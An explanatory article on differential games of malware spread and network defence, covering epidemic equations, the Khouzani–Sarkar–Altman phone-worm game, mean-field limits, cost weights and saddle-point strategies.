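# Differential games of infection and defence on networks

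## What a differential game of infection is

A differential game is a contest in which two or more sides influence the same system as it changes continuously over time. In a differential game of infection, the system is a computer network with malware spreading through it. At each moment, the attacker chooses how the malware behaves, and the defender chooses how hard to patch, quarantine or repair machines. Differential equations describe how fast the number of infected machines rises or falls as a result. Researchers use these games to work out when a defence should start, how strong it should be and when it can safely stop, given that the attacker is also planning ahead.

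Khouzani, Sarkar and Altman (2011), in *A Dynamic Game Solution to Malware Attack*, simulated the spread of a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next, among 400 mobile phones served by eight base stations. An infected phone contacts numbers at random and tries to pass the worm on. The base stations send out a security patch. A clean phone that installs the patch becomes immune. On an infected phone, the patch may remove the worm or fail, or the worm may block the installation.

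Patches travel over the same radio channels as other traffic, so sending them out at full speed degrades the network's service. The network can also slow the worm by having phones refuse a share of incoming connections. But a phone cannot tell which connections come from infected phones, so it refuses legitimate ones at the same rate.

The worm's author faces a dilemma too. The worm can kill its host, for instance by draining the battery or corrupting the start-up software. This harms the network immediately, but a dead phone can't infect others or yield more stolen data. If the author waits, a patch may reach the phone first. The author's best time to start killing phones therefore depends on how fast the network sends patches, which in turn depends on when the network expects the killing to start.

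In this example, each phone is a *node*. The *state* is the set of numbers that describe the network at a given moment. Here, they are the shares of nodes that are susceptible (clean but open to infection), infected, recovered (immune) and dead, which add up to one. The *players* are the network and the malware, or rather the people who program them. A *control path* is a player's choice of effort at every moment from start to end, such as "patch at full rate for ninety minutes, then stop".

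In this game, the network controls the rate of patching and the probability that a phone accepts a connection, which can never fall to zero because some service must continue. The worm's author controls only the rate at which infected phones die. Neither side can track the exact state of a large population of roaming phones, so each decides at the start how its controls will vary over time, based on how it expects the epidemic and its opponent to behave.

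The *horizon* is the length of time the game runs, four hours in the paper's numerical examples. *Damage* is the total loss over that time. Khouzani and colleagues add up terms for infected phones, dead phones, patch bandwidth and refused traffic, and allow a final term for the number of phones dead at the end. The defender tries to minimize this total and the attacker tries to maximize it, so the game is *zero-sum*. Its solution is a saddle point, a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing only its own.

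### Two kinds of epidemic

Beneath the game lies an epidemic model, which sorts a population into compartments and tracks the flow between them. In the SIR model the compartments are susceptible, infected and recovered, and a recovered node is immune for good. With S and I for the shares of susceptible and infected nodes, the infected share changes at the rate

dI/dt = βSI − δI

The infection rate β is the number of nodes that one infected node would infect per hour if every node it reached were susceptible. Only a share S of nodes is susceptible, so it infects βS nodes per hour. Infected nodes recover at a rate of δ per hour, so an infection lasts 1/δ hours on average. No nodes are added to the susceptible share, so it can only shrink.

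In the SIS model recovery brings no immunity. A recovered node goes straight back to being susceptible, every node is always one or the other, and S is simply 1 − I:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I) − δI

Malware follows the SIR model if machines are repaired with a patch that closes the security hole, and the SIS model if they are wiped and the same flawed software is reinstalled.

The ratio β/δ is the reproduction number, the average number of nodes that one infected node would infect before recovering if all the others were susceptible. Epidemiologists write it R₀, but Khouzani and colleagues use that symbol for the share of nodes that hand out patches. An infection that enters a clean network grows if the ratio is above one and dies out otherwise.

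If β = 0.5 and δ = 0.25 per hour, the reproduction number is 2. Starting from a handful of infected nodes, the infection under SIR grows until only half the nodes remain susceptible, then shrinks, and about a fifth of the nodes never catch it. Under SIS, at the same rates, the infection grows until half the nodes are infected and stays at that level.

That leftover fifth was once a surprise. *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics* (Kermack and McKendrick, 1927) showed that an epidemic can end without running out of victims or the germ weakening, which were the two common explanations. Once the density of susceptible people falls below a threshold, an infected person is more likely to recover or die than to infect someone else. If a population starts slightly above the threshold, an epidemic pushes the number of susceptible people below it. For example, if the threshold is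 1,000 people per unit of area and 1,050 live there, about 100 fall ill and about 950 remain uninfected. Near the threshold, a small rise in the infection rate can therefore set off a large outbreak, and a defender may need only a small cut in the rate to prevent one.

Huang and Zhu (2021) note in their review, *Game-Theoretic Frameworks for Epidemic Spreading and Human Decision-making*, that most work on deterministic epidemic equations studies where the infection settles in the long run and which threshold determines this. A differential game with a short horizon focuses on the path the epidemic takes. The players change the rates while the epidemic runs, and the game may end long before the infection settles.

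In the phone case, refusing connections scales down the infection rate. Patching moves both infected and susceptible nodes into the recovered compartment, whereas plain SIR lets only infected nodes recover. Killing moves infected nodes into a fourth compartment, for the dead. A defender who is certain to beat the worm eventually can still suffer most of the damage in the first hour.

Both equations rely on homogeneous mixing, the assumption that every node is equally likely to contact every other, which is why they contain the product of S and I. This is roughly true for a worm that tries random phone numbers, but not for one that passes between devices whose owners keep meeting the same people.

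### Three neighbouring problems

Optimal control uses the same apparatus of state, control path, horizon and damage, but only one side chooses. In an example close to the phone game, Khouzani, Altman and Sarkar, in *Optimal Quarantining of Wireless Malware Through Reception Gain Control*, let the defender shorten the range over which devices communicate. A shorter range slows the worm and also weakens the network, and the best path over time minimises a cost that reflects both. If J is the damage, u the defender's control path and v the attacker's, optimal control looks for

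min over u of J(u)

whereas the game looks for

min over u of the max over v of J(u, v)

The defender wants the path whose worst case is least bad. If the attacker's path were fixed and known, the game would reduce to an optimal control problem for the defender.

The game is harder to solve than an optimal-control problem, but its schedule comes with a guarantee against an attacker who anticipates the defence. An optimal-control schedule fits one particular attacker. If it is tuned to a worm that kills its hosts at a steady rate, it is not guaranteed to work against an author who has worked out the schedule and planned around it. When the worm's behaviour is fixed and known, however, the optimal-control schedule does at least as well as the game's, and usually better. The choice between the two therefore depends on how much foresight the defender should assume the attacker has.

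Security investment games leave out time instead. Khouzani and colleagues describe two such models, in which each user decides whether to install a protective measure based on their own costs and benefits. The result is a Nash equilibrium, a set of decisions that no user would want to change alone. The users play only against one another, and both their decisions and the malware's behaviour stay fixed. These models are useful for studying who will pay for protection before an outbreak, but they cannot represent a strategy that changes over time, such as patching heavily at first and easing off later.

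Stochastic games include both time and an opponent, but they are usually played in discrete stages. An attacker might try to break into a company's web server while an administrator decides whether to inspect it. Their two choices together set the probabilities of what happens next, such as the server being compromised without anyone noticing. The state is typically one of a list of situations, and each side picks from a list of moves, which works well for modelling an intrusion into a few machines.

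In the phone game, chance averages out because Khouzani and colleagues start from random meetings between nodes and let the number of nodes grow without limit, so that the shares follow smooth equations. This is a mean-field approximation, and Huang and Zhu warn that its error can be considerable when the population is small, or when only a few members of a large one are infected. The second condition holds in the opening minutes of most outbreaks. In a real network, a worm can die out by chance after infecting only a few hosts, whereas in the 2011 equations the infected share can become tiny but never reaches zero. Stochastic differential games, which add random noise to the equations, fall somewhere between the two.

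### History

The epidemic side is older. Kermack and McKendrick took up a problem that Ross and Hudson had worked on between 1915 and 1917, and compared their simplest equations with weekly plague deaths in Bombay from December 1905 to July 1906. The curve roughly fit the data, but they warned against using it to estimate any constants, because plague reached people through rats and fleas and none of their assumptions strictly held. According to MathWorld's *Kermack-McKendrick Model*, the model was then neglected for decades until Anderson and May brought it back to prominence in 1979.

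Differential games grew out of work on missiles chasing aircraft. In 1948 the mathematician Rufus Isaacs joined the RAND Corporation, a research organisation then working largely on military problems for the US Air Force. Colleagues there kept proposing rules for how a missile might chase an aircraft, and for each rule someone found an evasive manoeuvre that defeated it. MacTutor's *Rufus Philip Isaacs* quotes a recollection that the crucial idea was that one could not work out how the missile should chase without also asking how the aircraft should best evade.

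Isaacs's first report on the subject, *Games of Pursuit*, followed in November 1951. In one of its problems, a driver tries to run down a pedestrian in a large, empty parking lot. The positions of the car and pedestrian are the state, steering is the control, and the time until capture corresponds to the damage in an infection game.

A journal rejected the report, and colleagues objected that the work was too hard or that it lacked an existence theorem, a proof that the games have solutions. *Differential Games II* (Isaacs, 1954) took up the formal definition of such a game. It was one of four memoranda that summed up the RAND research. *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games* (Breitner, 2003) recounts that the theory appeared only in RAND's internal papers until Isaacs published his book in 1965. Four years later, Isaacs was still complaining that readers missed the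 point. He thought that much of classical mathematics consisted of "one-player games", and that adding a second player with opposing aims changed the nature of the problem.

Researchers had meanwhile applied epidemic equations to computer viruses. IBM's *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) combined such models with a statistical analysis of incidents in a large, stable sample of PCs. Only a small fraction of known viruses had appeared in real incidents, partly because many were below the epidemic threshold. Those that did spread grew more slowly than exponentially, and models in which people exchange software locally could account for this. The finding cast doubt on the assumption of homogeneous mixing even before fast internet worms appeared.

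The Nimda worm spread by four different mechanisms, and the survey *Computer Virus Propagation Models* found no existing model that covered such mixtures.

By 2010 Khouzani, Sarkar and Altman had published several one-sided studies, some on the best defence and some on the most damaging attack. Others had applied game theory to network security, often with only a few possible actions. The 2011 paper combined the two approaches. It also used a general theorem from a 1971 book on differential games to supply the existence proof that Isaacs's colleagues had missed.

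In the longer version of the paper, but not the conference version, the work is described as believed to be the first to combine epidemic models with a dynamic game for worms in wireless networks. The claim is narrow. Alpcan and Başar had already published a game of intrusion detection in 2004, against a worm that varies its activity over time, though it did not cover the defence that follows detection.

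Later work changed both the networks and the players. *Differential Game-Based Strategies for Preventing Malware Propagation in Wireless Sensor Networks* applied the approach to networks of small sensing devices. Huang and Zhu, who focus mainly on human disease, present a differential game with any number of players, each of whom adjusts the strength of their own contacts. The game has no attacker, and the infection spreads among the players.

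## How the spread of infection is written as equations

### The phone game, term by term

Khouzani and colleagues describe the phone network with three equations, one each for the shares of nodes that are susceptible (S), infected (I) and dead (D). The recovered share needs no equation because it is the remainder.

dS/dt = −b r I S − m p S

dI/dt = b r I S − q m p I − k I

dD/dt = k I

The defender sets r, the share of incoming messages that phones accept, and p, the patching effort, which runs from 0 to 1. The attacker sets k, the rate at which the malware disables infected phones. The other letters are constants.

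The product b r I S is the flow of new infections. Suppose that 80 of the 400 phones carry the worm and 320 are clean, which makes 80 × 320 = 25,600 pairs in which one phone could infect the other. If each infected phone calls each clean phone 0.00375 times an hour on average, the clean phones receive 96 calls an hour from infected phones. When they accept every call (r = 1), 96 phones an hour catch the worm, which is 24% of the network. The calculation in shares gives the same rate, since b = 400 × 0.00375 = 1.5 and b I S = 1.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24. So b is the number of phones that one infected phone calls per hour, the same quantity as β in the SIR model.

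Patches come from base stations, which the worm cannot infect, so the term m p S contains no I. The constant m is the rate at which a phone receives the patch when the stations send at full effort. It is the number of base stations multiplied by the rate at which each one reaches a given phone.

An infected phone is in contact with the base stations as often as a clean one, but the patch heals it only with efficacy q. At q = 1 the patch works as well on infected phones as on clean ones. At q = 0 it closes the security hole in clean phones but has no effect on infected ones, which stay infected until the worm kills them.

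To compute one step, keep the 400 phones and set m = 0.5 per hour, p = 1, q = 0.5 and k = 0.2 per hour. (These figures are only for easy arithmetic.) The rates of change per hour are:

dS/dt = −0.24 − 0.40 = −0.64

dI/dt = 0.24 − 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.15

dD/dt = 0.04

Over six minutes, a tenth of an hour, the rates barely change. The susceptible share falls from 0.8 to 0.736, the infected share rises from 0.2 to 0.215, and 0.004 of the phones die. The remaining 0.045 have recovered. When the calculation is repeated from the new shares, the infected share rises at 0.14 per hour instead of 0.15. A computer repeats this calculation with much smaller steps until it reaches the horizon.

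The infected share grows while b r S is larger than q m p + k. With these numbers, it stops growing once S drops below 0.45/1.5 = 0.3. If phones refuse half of all calls, it stops much earlier, at S = 0.6. The attacker's killing of phones, k, also holds the infection back. Without it, and with no calls refused, the infected share would grow until S fell to about 0.17.

In the longer version of the paper, Khouzani and colleagues prove that no permitted choice of r, p and k can push a share below zero or the total above one. This is because each outflow is proportional to the share it drains, so it shrinks as that share does. Neither player therefore has to check whether a plan leads to an impossible state.

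### From random calls to smooth equations

In the six minutes just computed, 1.6 phones died according to the equations. A real network loses a whole number of phones, and that number depends on chance because calls and failures happen at random moments. The equations describe how the shares change when the network is very large.

According to *An elementary proof of convergence to the mean-field equations* (2015), the mathematician Thomas Kurtz's papers of 1970 and 1971 were the first to prove that the random process converges to the differential equations, with an SIS infection in which any node can infect any other as the example. For any fixed tolerance, such as one percentage point, and any finite length of time, the probability that the random infected share differs from the equation's solution by more than the tolerance at any moment in that time goes to zero as the number of nodes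 N grows.

The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, according to *Mean field limit of local density-dependent Markov processes on weighted Erdos-Renyi graphs* (2020). For 400 phones, 1/√N is one twentieth, and for a million it is one thousandth. The actual error is this number multiplied by a factor that depends on the rates. A hundredfold increase in nodes therefore reduces the error only tenfold.

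The theorem requires that the chance of two phones making contact in the next minute not depend on when they last did. Khouzani and colleagues rely on earlier proofs that this is roughly true of devices that wander at random over a large area, provided they move fast and have a short radio range. The contact rate for each pair must also shrink as N grows, since otherwise b, which is N times that rate, would grow without limit. The rate does shrink if the area expands along with the number of devices, because any two of them then meet less often. The theorem also assumes that a fixed share of nodes is infected at the start, so it does not cover an outbreak that begins with a single machine, however large the network.

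The restriction to a finite time matters most for SIS. The SIS equation can settle at half the nodes infected and stay there forever. In any finite network, however, all nodes will eventually be healthy at the same time, and the infection cannot restart after that. This may take an extremely long time. A four-hour game ends well before the difference shows, provided the outbreak has got past its first few infections.

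Kurtz's result covers only fixed rates, but the players of a game keep changing them. *Mean field for Markov Decision Processes* (Gast, Gaujal and Le Boudec, 2010) deals with a random system of N objects whose rates are changed by one controller. It proves that, as N grows, the control path that is best for the differential equations becomes as good as any strategy for the random system. The paper tests this on a worm whose author decides when to start killing infected nodes while the defence stays fixed. The path computed from the equations was close to the true optimum with only ten nodes, and it did over 20% more damage than the best constant killing rate.

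Although a game has two controllers, their paths can be treated as one if both are fixed at the start, and the predicted damage still converges. Gast and colleagues had no general proof of convergence for feedback strategies, which adjust effort to the state observed at the time, though they expected these to do better in practice, especially in small networks. Their error bound also grows exponentially with the time horizon, so it is much looser for a game lasting weeks than for one lasting hours.

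### What homogeneous mixing leaves out

One of Gast and colleagues' assumptions makes homogeneous mixing easy to picture. Swapping the labels of any two nodes in the same state would not change how the system evolves. Anything that does affect this, whether a node's position, its operating system or its owner's habits, must therefore be part of the node's state.

The equations for a fully mixed population can hold even when some nodes are not directly linked. The 2020 paper on random graphs, in which each pair of nodes has the same chance of a link, proves that the equations still hold if there are enough links. They fail when the network is sparse or has structure, such as offices whose machines communicate mostly with others in the same office.

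There are two main ways to put that structure back. One is to write a separate set of equations for each kind of node.

### Sorting nodes into types

Eshghi, Khouzani and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Patching in Clustered Malware Epidemics*, divide the network into M types. Nodes of the same type mix evenly, and each pair of types has its own contact rate. In the notation of the phone game, the equations for type i are:

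dS_i/dt = −S_i Σ_j b_ji I_j − S_i Σ_j m_ji p_j

dI_i/dt = S_i Σ_j b_ji I_j − I_i Σ_j q_ji m_ji p_j

S_i and I_i are shares of type i's own nodes, and Σ_j is the sum over all types. b_ji is the rate at which infected nodes of type j contact nodes of type i. The defender chooses a patching effort p_j for the dispatchers of each type j. This model has no killing and no refused calls.

A type can be a neighbourhood, since malware that travels by Bluetooth, such as Cabir, spreads mainly to nearby devices. It can be an operating system, with infection rates of zero into any type the malware cannot run on. It can also be a block of internet addresses, for a worm that scans its own block more heavily than others. Patches have their own rates, m_ji, because a patch may travel over a faster channel than the malware or may not suit some types of machine.

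Suppose two offices of equal size each form a type. An infected machine contacts 2 machines an hour in its own office and 0.1 in the other. If 10% of office A carries the malware and office B is clean, A's infected share rises by 0.9 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.18 per hour and B's by only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, before any patching. A homogeneous model includes only the overall infected share, 5%, and does not distinguish between the offices. With separate equations for each office, the defender can see that there is still time to patch B.

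Eshghi and colleagues also let patched nodes pass the patch on. The patch then spreads like a rival epidemic, so the growing share of recovered nodes replaces the fixed supply of dispatchers in each patching term. This cures the network faster, but the patch is harder to contain. For example, Welchia, a worm written to counter the Blaster worm, quickly destabilised important parts of the internet.

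### Giving each node its own equation

The other approach drops shares altogether and follows the probability that each particular node carries the malware. Huang and Zhu (2019), in *A Differential Game Approach to Decentralized Virus-Resistant Weight Adaptation Policy*, use it for an SIS infection. If x_i is the probability that node i is infected at a given moment, then

dx_i/dt = (1 − x_i) Σ_j w_ij b_j x_j − s_i x_i

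The weight w_ij measures how intensively node i communicates with node j, and is zero if they never do. The constant b_j is the rate at which node j passes on the infection, and s_i is the rate at which node i recovers. The factor 1 − x_i appears because only a clean node can become infected.

In an example network of three machines, machine 1 communicates with machine 2, and 2 with 3, but 1 and 3 never communicate. Each link has weight 1, and each infection rate is 1 per hour. No machine recovers, which makes the exact answer easy to find. Machine 1 starts out infected and the others start clean.

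At first x_2 rises at a rate of 1 per hour and x_3 does not rise, because machine 3's only neighbour is still clean. Homogeneous mixing would put machines 2 and 3 at equal risk. After one hour, the equations give infection probabilities of 67% for machine 2 and 32% for machine 3, compared with exact values of 63% and 26%.

The gap comes from treating neighbours as independent. Machine 3 can only have caught the malware from machine 2, so machine 2 is always infected when machine 3 is, and machine 3 can never infect it. The chance that machine 2 is clean while machine 3 is infected is therefore zero, but the equation for machine 2 represents it with the term (1 − x_2) x_3. This term wrongly raises x_2, which then raises x_3 further.

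The same effect occurs in larger networks, but it is weaker. Infected nodes cluster because they infect one another, so a node next to an infected one is more likely than average to be infected already. The product (1 − x_i) x_j therefore overstates the probability that node i is clean while its neighbour j is infected. As a result, the exact infection probability in SIS never exceeds the approximate one, according to *Optimal Vaccine Allocation to Control Epidemic Outbreaks in Arbitrary Networks* (2013). *Some aspects of the Markovian SIRS epidemic on networks* (2019) reports that mathematicians have proved that neighbours' infections are positively correlated for SIS and SIR, but that the corresponding inequality is still a conjecture for SIRS, where immunity wears off.

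The 2019 paper concludes that the approximation is safe to use for preventing an epidemic, which is right if the only goal is to stop the infection. In a game, the defender also tries to limit spending on patches and the loss of traffic, and planning for a larger epidemic than the real one can lead to too much of either.

The individual equations capture the effect of the network's shape on whether an infection survives. In the 2013 paper's model, if every node has the same infection rate b and recovery rate s, the infection dies out when s is greater than b times the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 elsewhere. Roughly, this eigenvalue measures how well the network lets an infection keep circulating. For three machines in a row it is √2, about 1.41, and linking machines 1 and 3 as well raises it to 2. With b = 1 and s = 1.5, the infection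 therefore dies out in the row but persists in the triangle.

A more detailed model needs more equations. Each phone is in one of four conditions, so 400 phones have 4^400 possible combinations, a number with 241 digits. An exact treatment of an arbitrary network needs one equation for each combination. *Concentration and mean field approximation results for Markov processes on large networks* (2024) notes that such a system is intractable even for graphs of moderate size. Following each phone separately under the independence assumption takes 1,200 equations, three per phone. Grouping the phones into eight types, one for each base station, reduces this to 24, and assuming homogeneous mixing reduces it to 3.

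More detailed models also require more estimates. A model with eight types needs 64 contact rates, and a model of 400 individual phones needs up to 159,600 weights. Estimating these may be possible for a company network with good logs, but not for roaming phones. If the estimates are poor, a model with more equations can easily be less reliable than a simpler one.

### More states for real behaviour

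The same method can describe machines that do more than catch, spread and lose an infection. Each new kind of behaviour adds a state and the flows in and out of it.

The battery-powered nodes of a wireless sensor network spend much of their time asleep to save energy. For this reason, the model in *Differential Game-Based Strategies for Preventing Malware Propagation in Wireless Sensor Networks*, by Shigen Shen and colleagues, has seven states. *Reliability Evaluation for Clustered WSNs under Malware Propagation*, by Shen, Huang and colleagues (2016), lists the states of a similar model. A node can be susceptible, infected or recovered, and in each case awake or asleep, or it can be dead.

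Nodes fall asleep and wake up without changing their infection status. Malware spreads only from awake infected nodes to awake susceptible ones, and patches reach only awake nodes. Any node, awake or asleep, can die when malware drains its battery, and an attacker can also use the malware to destroy an awake infected node. Recovered nodes can become susceptible again because a patch protects against known malware but not the next version.

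In the phone game's notation, these transitions change the infected shares as follows. Write I for the awake infected share, I_z for the sleeping one, f and g for the rates of falling asleep and waking, and e for the rate of death from an empty battery:

dI/dt = b r I S − q m p I − k I − e I − f I + g I_z

dI_z/dt = f I − g I_z − e I_z

The susceptible and recovered shares split in the same way. Adding one equation for the dead gives seven in total, but six are enough because the shares add up to one.

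Sleep favours the defender, at least in this form of the model. If every node is awake a third of the time, whatever its condition, the flow of new infections falls to a ninth of what it would be without sleep, because an infection needs two nodes awake at once. Patching falls only to a third, because it needs just one awake node besides the dispatcher. However, sleeping infected nodes cannot be patched, and they may restart the outbreak if the defender stops too soon. The benefit also depends on nodes keeping to their schedule, so malware that stopped its hosts from sleeping would undo much of it.

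*Epidemic spreading in wireless sensor networks with node sleep scheduling* (2023) uses a smaller model with four states, since its nodes never become immune. A sleeping infected node can neither spread the infection nor recover from it.

Other models add a latent state for nodes that have received the malware but have not yet started running it. *GTI-mSEMP Framework* (2026) has such a state, and it also changes how the two sides affect recovery. In the phone game each term of the equations contains only one player's control. In the 2026 model both players act on the same rate:

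recovery rate = base rate × (1 + η d) / (1 + μ a)

The defender's effort d raises the rate, the attacker's effort a lowers it, and η and μ measure how strongly each effort affects it. If both constants are 1, full effort by the defender alone doubles the rate, and full effort by both sides leaves it unchanged. This form is realistic for malware that resists removal, but it makes the game harder to analyse because the value of an extra hour of repair work depends on what the attacker is doing at the same moment.

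### Which rates the players control

After writing down the flows, the modeller must still decide whether each rate is constant, chosen by the defender or chosen by the attacker. Each decision involves assumptions about what the players can do in practice.

Contact is the rate that both sides can most plausibly change. In the phone game, the defender lowers r for the whole network at once. Every phone must follow the same timetable, but none has to know which others are infected. Huang and Zhu instead let each node set its own weights w_ij, so it can reduce contact with risky neighbours while keeping contact with safe ones. To do this, a node needs to estimate how likely each neighbour is to be infected. In their model, it calculates this from the equations, which requires knowing the weights, rates and starting probabilities.

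The attacker can also change the contact rate. In Khouzani and Sarkar, *Maximum Damage Battery Depletion Attack in Mobile Sensor Networks*, the malware can boost its host's transmission range and scan for victims more often. It then spreads faster but is easier to detect and drains the battery sooner. In the 2011 game, b is constant, so the attacker can decide when to kill phones but not how aggressively the worm spreads.

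Using patching as a control assumes that a patch exists. Eshghi and colleagues begin the game once someone has detected the infection and produced the patch. The starting share of infected nodes includes all the spread before that point, and no strategy in the game can reduce it. Patching also assumes that the dispatchers are immune and that infected phones keep answering them. Khouzani and colleagues justify the second assumption by noting that a phone that refused every call from a base station would reveal that it was infected.

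The rate of recovery without a patch is usually a constant, as s_i is for Huang and Zhu. They doubt that vaccination works well against malware that changes quickly and is hard to detect, so their nodes defend themselves only by adjusting their contact with other nodes. Making recovery a control would assume that the defender can find infected machines, has staff to clean them, and can speed up that work on demand.

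The attacker chooses k, the rate at which the worm kills infected phones. The model assumes that the worm carries its killing schedule and follows it on every infected phone without further orders. Khouzani and colleagues cap k because a phone's processor can run destructive code only so fast. They also let k drop to zero at any time, so the worm can pause its killing and spread again. A worm that could not stop killing once it had started would give the attacker fewer options and be easier to defend against.

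## What each side wants and what it knows

### Adding up the damage

The equations of the phone game show where an infection goes under any pair of plans. To rank the plans, the players also need a score. Khouzani and colleagues use a single number, the damage J. With T for the horizon, and r, p and k for accepted calls, patching and killing as before, it is

J = ∫ from 0 to T of [c_I I + c_D D + c_P p + c_R (1 − r)] dt + C_D D(T)

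The expression in square brackets is the cost per hour at one moment, and the integral adds it up over the game.

The first term charges for infected phones. While a phone is infected, the worm can eavesdrop on its traffic and on traffic nearby, or alter and destroy it, so the cost grows with every hour of infection. Dead phones also cost something every hour, because they are out of service for the rest of the game. The third term is the bandwidth that the dispatchers use when they send patches, where c_P is the hourly cost of patching at full effort. The fourth is the traffic lost to quarantine, in proportion to the share of calls that phones refuse. (The paper writes this term as −c_R r, which lowers every total by the same amount and so changes no decision.)

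The last term is the terminal cost, a single charge on the share of phones dead at the end. Without it, a phone killed at the start of a four-hour game would cost 24 times as much as one killed ten minutes before the end, although both are equally useless the next day. The terminal cost adds the same amount for each, like the price of a replacement phone. The formula has no such charge for phones still infected at the end, so it treats them as harmless after that.

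In their numerical examples, Khouzani and colleagues set c_I = 10, c_D = 20, c_R = 15 and C_D = 0. Full patching costs 0.1 or 1 per hour, depending on whether a weight they list but leave out of the formula applies to it. Suppose that 20% of phones are infected, 5% are dead, and phones refuse half of all calls. The infected phones then cost 2 per hour, the dead ones 1, and the refused calls 7.5. At these weights, an hour of refusing half of all calls costs as much as an hour with three quarters of the network infected, so quarantine can reduce the total cost only if it prevents a lot of later infection.

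### Setting the weights

The paper assumes that a central unit already has the weights, but in practice the network operator would have to choose them. Only their ratios matter, since doubling all five doubles the damage of every plan and leaves the ranking unchanged. The operator could set the ratios by expressing all damage in money. If one unit of damage is $1,000, then with the weights above an infected phone costs $25 an hour, a dead phone $50 an hour, and a complete stop to traffic among the 400 phones $15,000 an hour. The operator can check these figures against its revenue and repair bills.

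Some costs are much harder to quantify. In *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats Using Game-Theory*, Rass, König and Schauer (2017) study long, stealthy intrusions and ask whether the defender should count infected machines or lost money, and how to value lost reputation. The cost of a reinstallation depends on how busy the machine is at the time. Experts tend to give their estimates in words. In one illustrative assessment, an expert rates the cost of patching as "low to medium" and its effectiveness as "low or high", because a patch works well if it closes the hole the attacker was going to use but does little if the attacker has already installed a back door. Rass and colleagues therefore replace each single figure with a probability distribution built from all the expert opinions. A differential game like the 2011 one needs actual numbers, so its operator would do better to solve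 it for several plausible sets of weights and see whether the plan changes.

The formula also assumes that costs are linear, so the fortieth infected phone adds as much cost as the first, and refusing the last tenth of calls adds as much as refusing the first tenth. Khouzani and colleagues chose this form because it is easier to analyse, and point out that several straight segments can approximate a curve. In Huang and Zhu's model, where nodes adjust their contacts with one another, each further cut in contact costs more than the last. That seems more realistic for traffic, since a network can usually drop its least important calls first.

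### Who commits first

The result of a game can depend on which player has to choose first. Suppose that malware can enter a company through one of two offices, and the defender has a single repair team. The damage is:

| | Attack on office A | Attack on office B |
|---|---|---|
| Team in office A | 2 | 10 |
| Team in office B | 10 | 2 |

If the defender commits first, the attacker strikes the other office and the damage is 10. This is the *upper value*, the least damage the defender can guarantee when the attacker replies with full knowledge of the defence. If the attacker commits first, the team goes to the right office and the damage is 2. This is the *lower value*, the most damage the attacker can guarantee when the defender has the last word. With u for the defender's plan and v for the attacker's, as before,

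upper value = min over u of the max over v of J(u, v)

lower value = max over v of the min over u of J(u, v)

The lower value can never exceed the upper value, because knowing the opponent's choice cannot hurt a player. Here the two values differ by 8, which is how much either player gains from that knowledge.

In the next example, the defender chooses how long to quarantine the network, and the attacker chooses whether to steal data quietly or destroy machines:

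| | Steal | Destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Long quarantine | 9 | 10 |
| Short quarantine | 4 | 14 |

A defender who commits first picks the long quarantine, whose worst case is 10 rather than 14. An attacker who commits first picks destruction, since the best reply to it still leaves damage of 10, while the best reply to theft leaves only 4. Both values are 10, and the pair "long quarantine, destroy" is a *saddle point*. With stars for the saddle-point plans and V for the damage they produce, called the *value* of the game, the condition is

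J(u*, v) ≤ V ≤ J(u, v*)

for every other plan u and v. In the table, this reads 9 ≤ 10 ≤ 14. If the attacker switches to theft, the damage falls, and if the defender shortens the quarantine, it rises.

At a saddle point, neither side gains by learning the other's plan. In the longer version of their paper, Khouzani and colleagues describe each player as choosing a strategy without knowing the opponent's, but prepared for the opponent to learn their choice and respond. If a game has several saddle points, the defender does not have to guess which one the attacker is following. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues note in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) that in a zero-sum game, a defender's plan from one equilibrium can be paired with an attacker's plan from any other without changing the payoffs.

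The two-office game has a saddle point only if the players may choose at random. If the defender tosses a coin to decide which office to send the team to, the expected damage is 6 wherever the attack comes, and an attacker who tosses a coin can guarantee the same 6. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, which covers this case and is stated in *Information Leakage Games* (2017), these two guaranteed values are equal if each player's set of choices is closed, bounded and without gaps, and the damage is convex in the defender's choice and concave in the attacker's. Khouzani and colleagues prove that the phone game has a saddle point without random choices.

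### The zero-sum premise

In the phone game, the attacker's reward is J and the network's is −J, so the two always add up to zero. Some conflicts do work this way, as in an example from *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) where a transport operator collects exactly the fine that a fare dodger pays. Malware rarely transfers value so exactly. Someone who steals data from phones gains nothing when the network spends bandwidth on patches, and loses a source of data when a phone dies. Even so, Huang and Zhu report that models of a central authority fighting an adversary are usually zero-sum.

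Including patch bandwidth in the attacker's reward is less of a problem than it looks, at least when both sides fix their plans at the start. The bandwidth spent and the calls refused then depend only on the defender's plan, so removing these two terms lowers the attacker's reward by the same amount whatever the attacker does, and the attacker's best reply does not change. The saddle-point plans therefore remain an equilibrium for an attacker who cares nothing about bandwidth. Korzhyk and colleagues discuss a wider class of such games, called strategically zero-sum, which keep most of the convenient properties of zero-sum games. The argument fails if the defender reacts to events, because an attacker who wanted to waste bandwidth might then stage a small outbreak just to provoke a large response, while a thief who didn't care about bandwidth would have no reason to.

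The weights on infected and dead phones are a bigger problem. With c_D = 20 and c_I = 10, the attacker in the model gains twice as much per hour from a dead phone as from an infected one. A data thief would never kill a phone. By not killing any, the thief does better than with the saddle-point attack and the network does no worse, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. Korzhyk and colleagues found the same mismatch in physical security, where an attacker's reward also depends on the cost of the attack and its propaganda value. None of the deployed airport and air-marshal systems they discuss is zero-sum.

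The premise can be defended because the saddle-point plan's guarantee holds even if the premise is false. The inequality J(u*, v) ≤ V holds for every attack v, whatever the motive, so a thief, a vandal and a programmer whose worm has a bug can each do damage of at most V. For this reason, Rass and colleagues recommend that a defender who doesn't know the attacker's payoffs replace them with the defender's own losses. The resulting equilibrium gives a provable bound on those losses.

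The cap applies only to attacks the model allows, which in the phone game differ only in the killing rate. A worm that spreads through a second security hole, or contacts more phones per hour than b, can do more damage than V. *Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021) makes the same exception for unforeseen exploits. It also warns against treating the computed attack as a forecast, because other attacks may serve the attacker equally well. A defender who prepared only for the computed attack would lose the protection of the cap.

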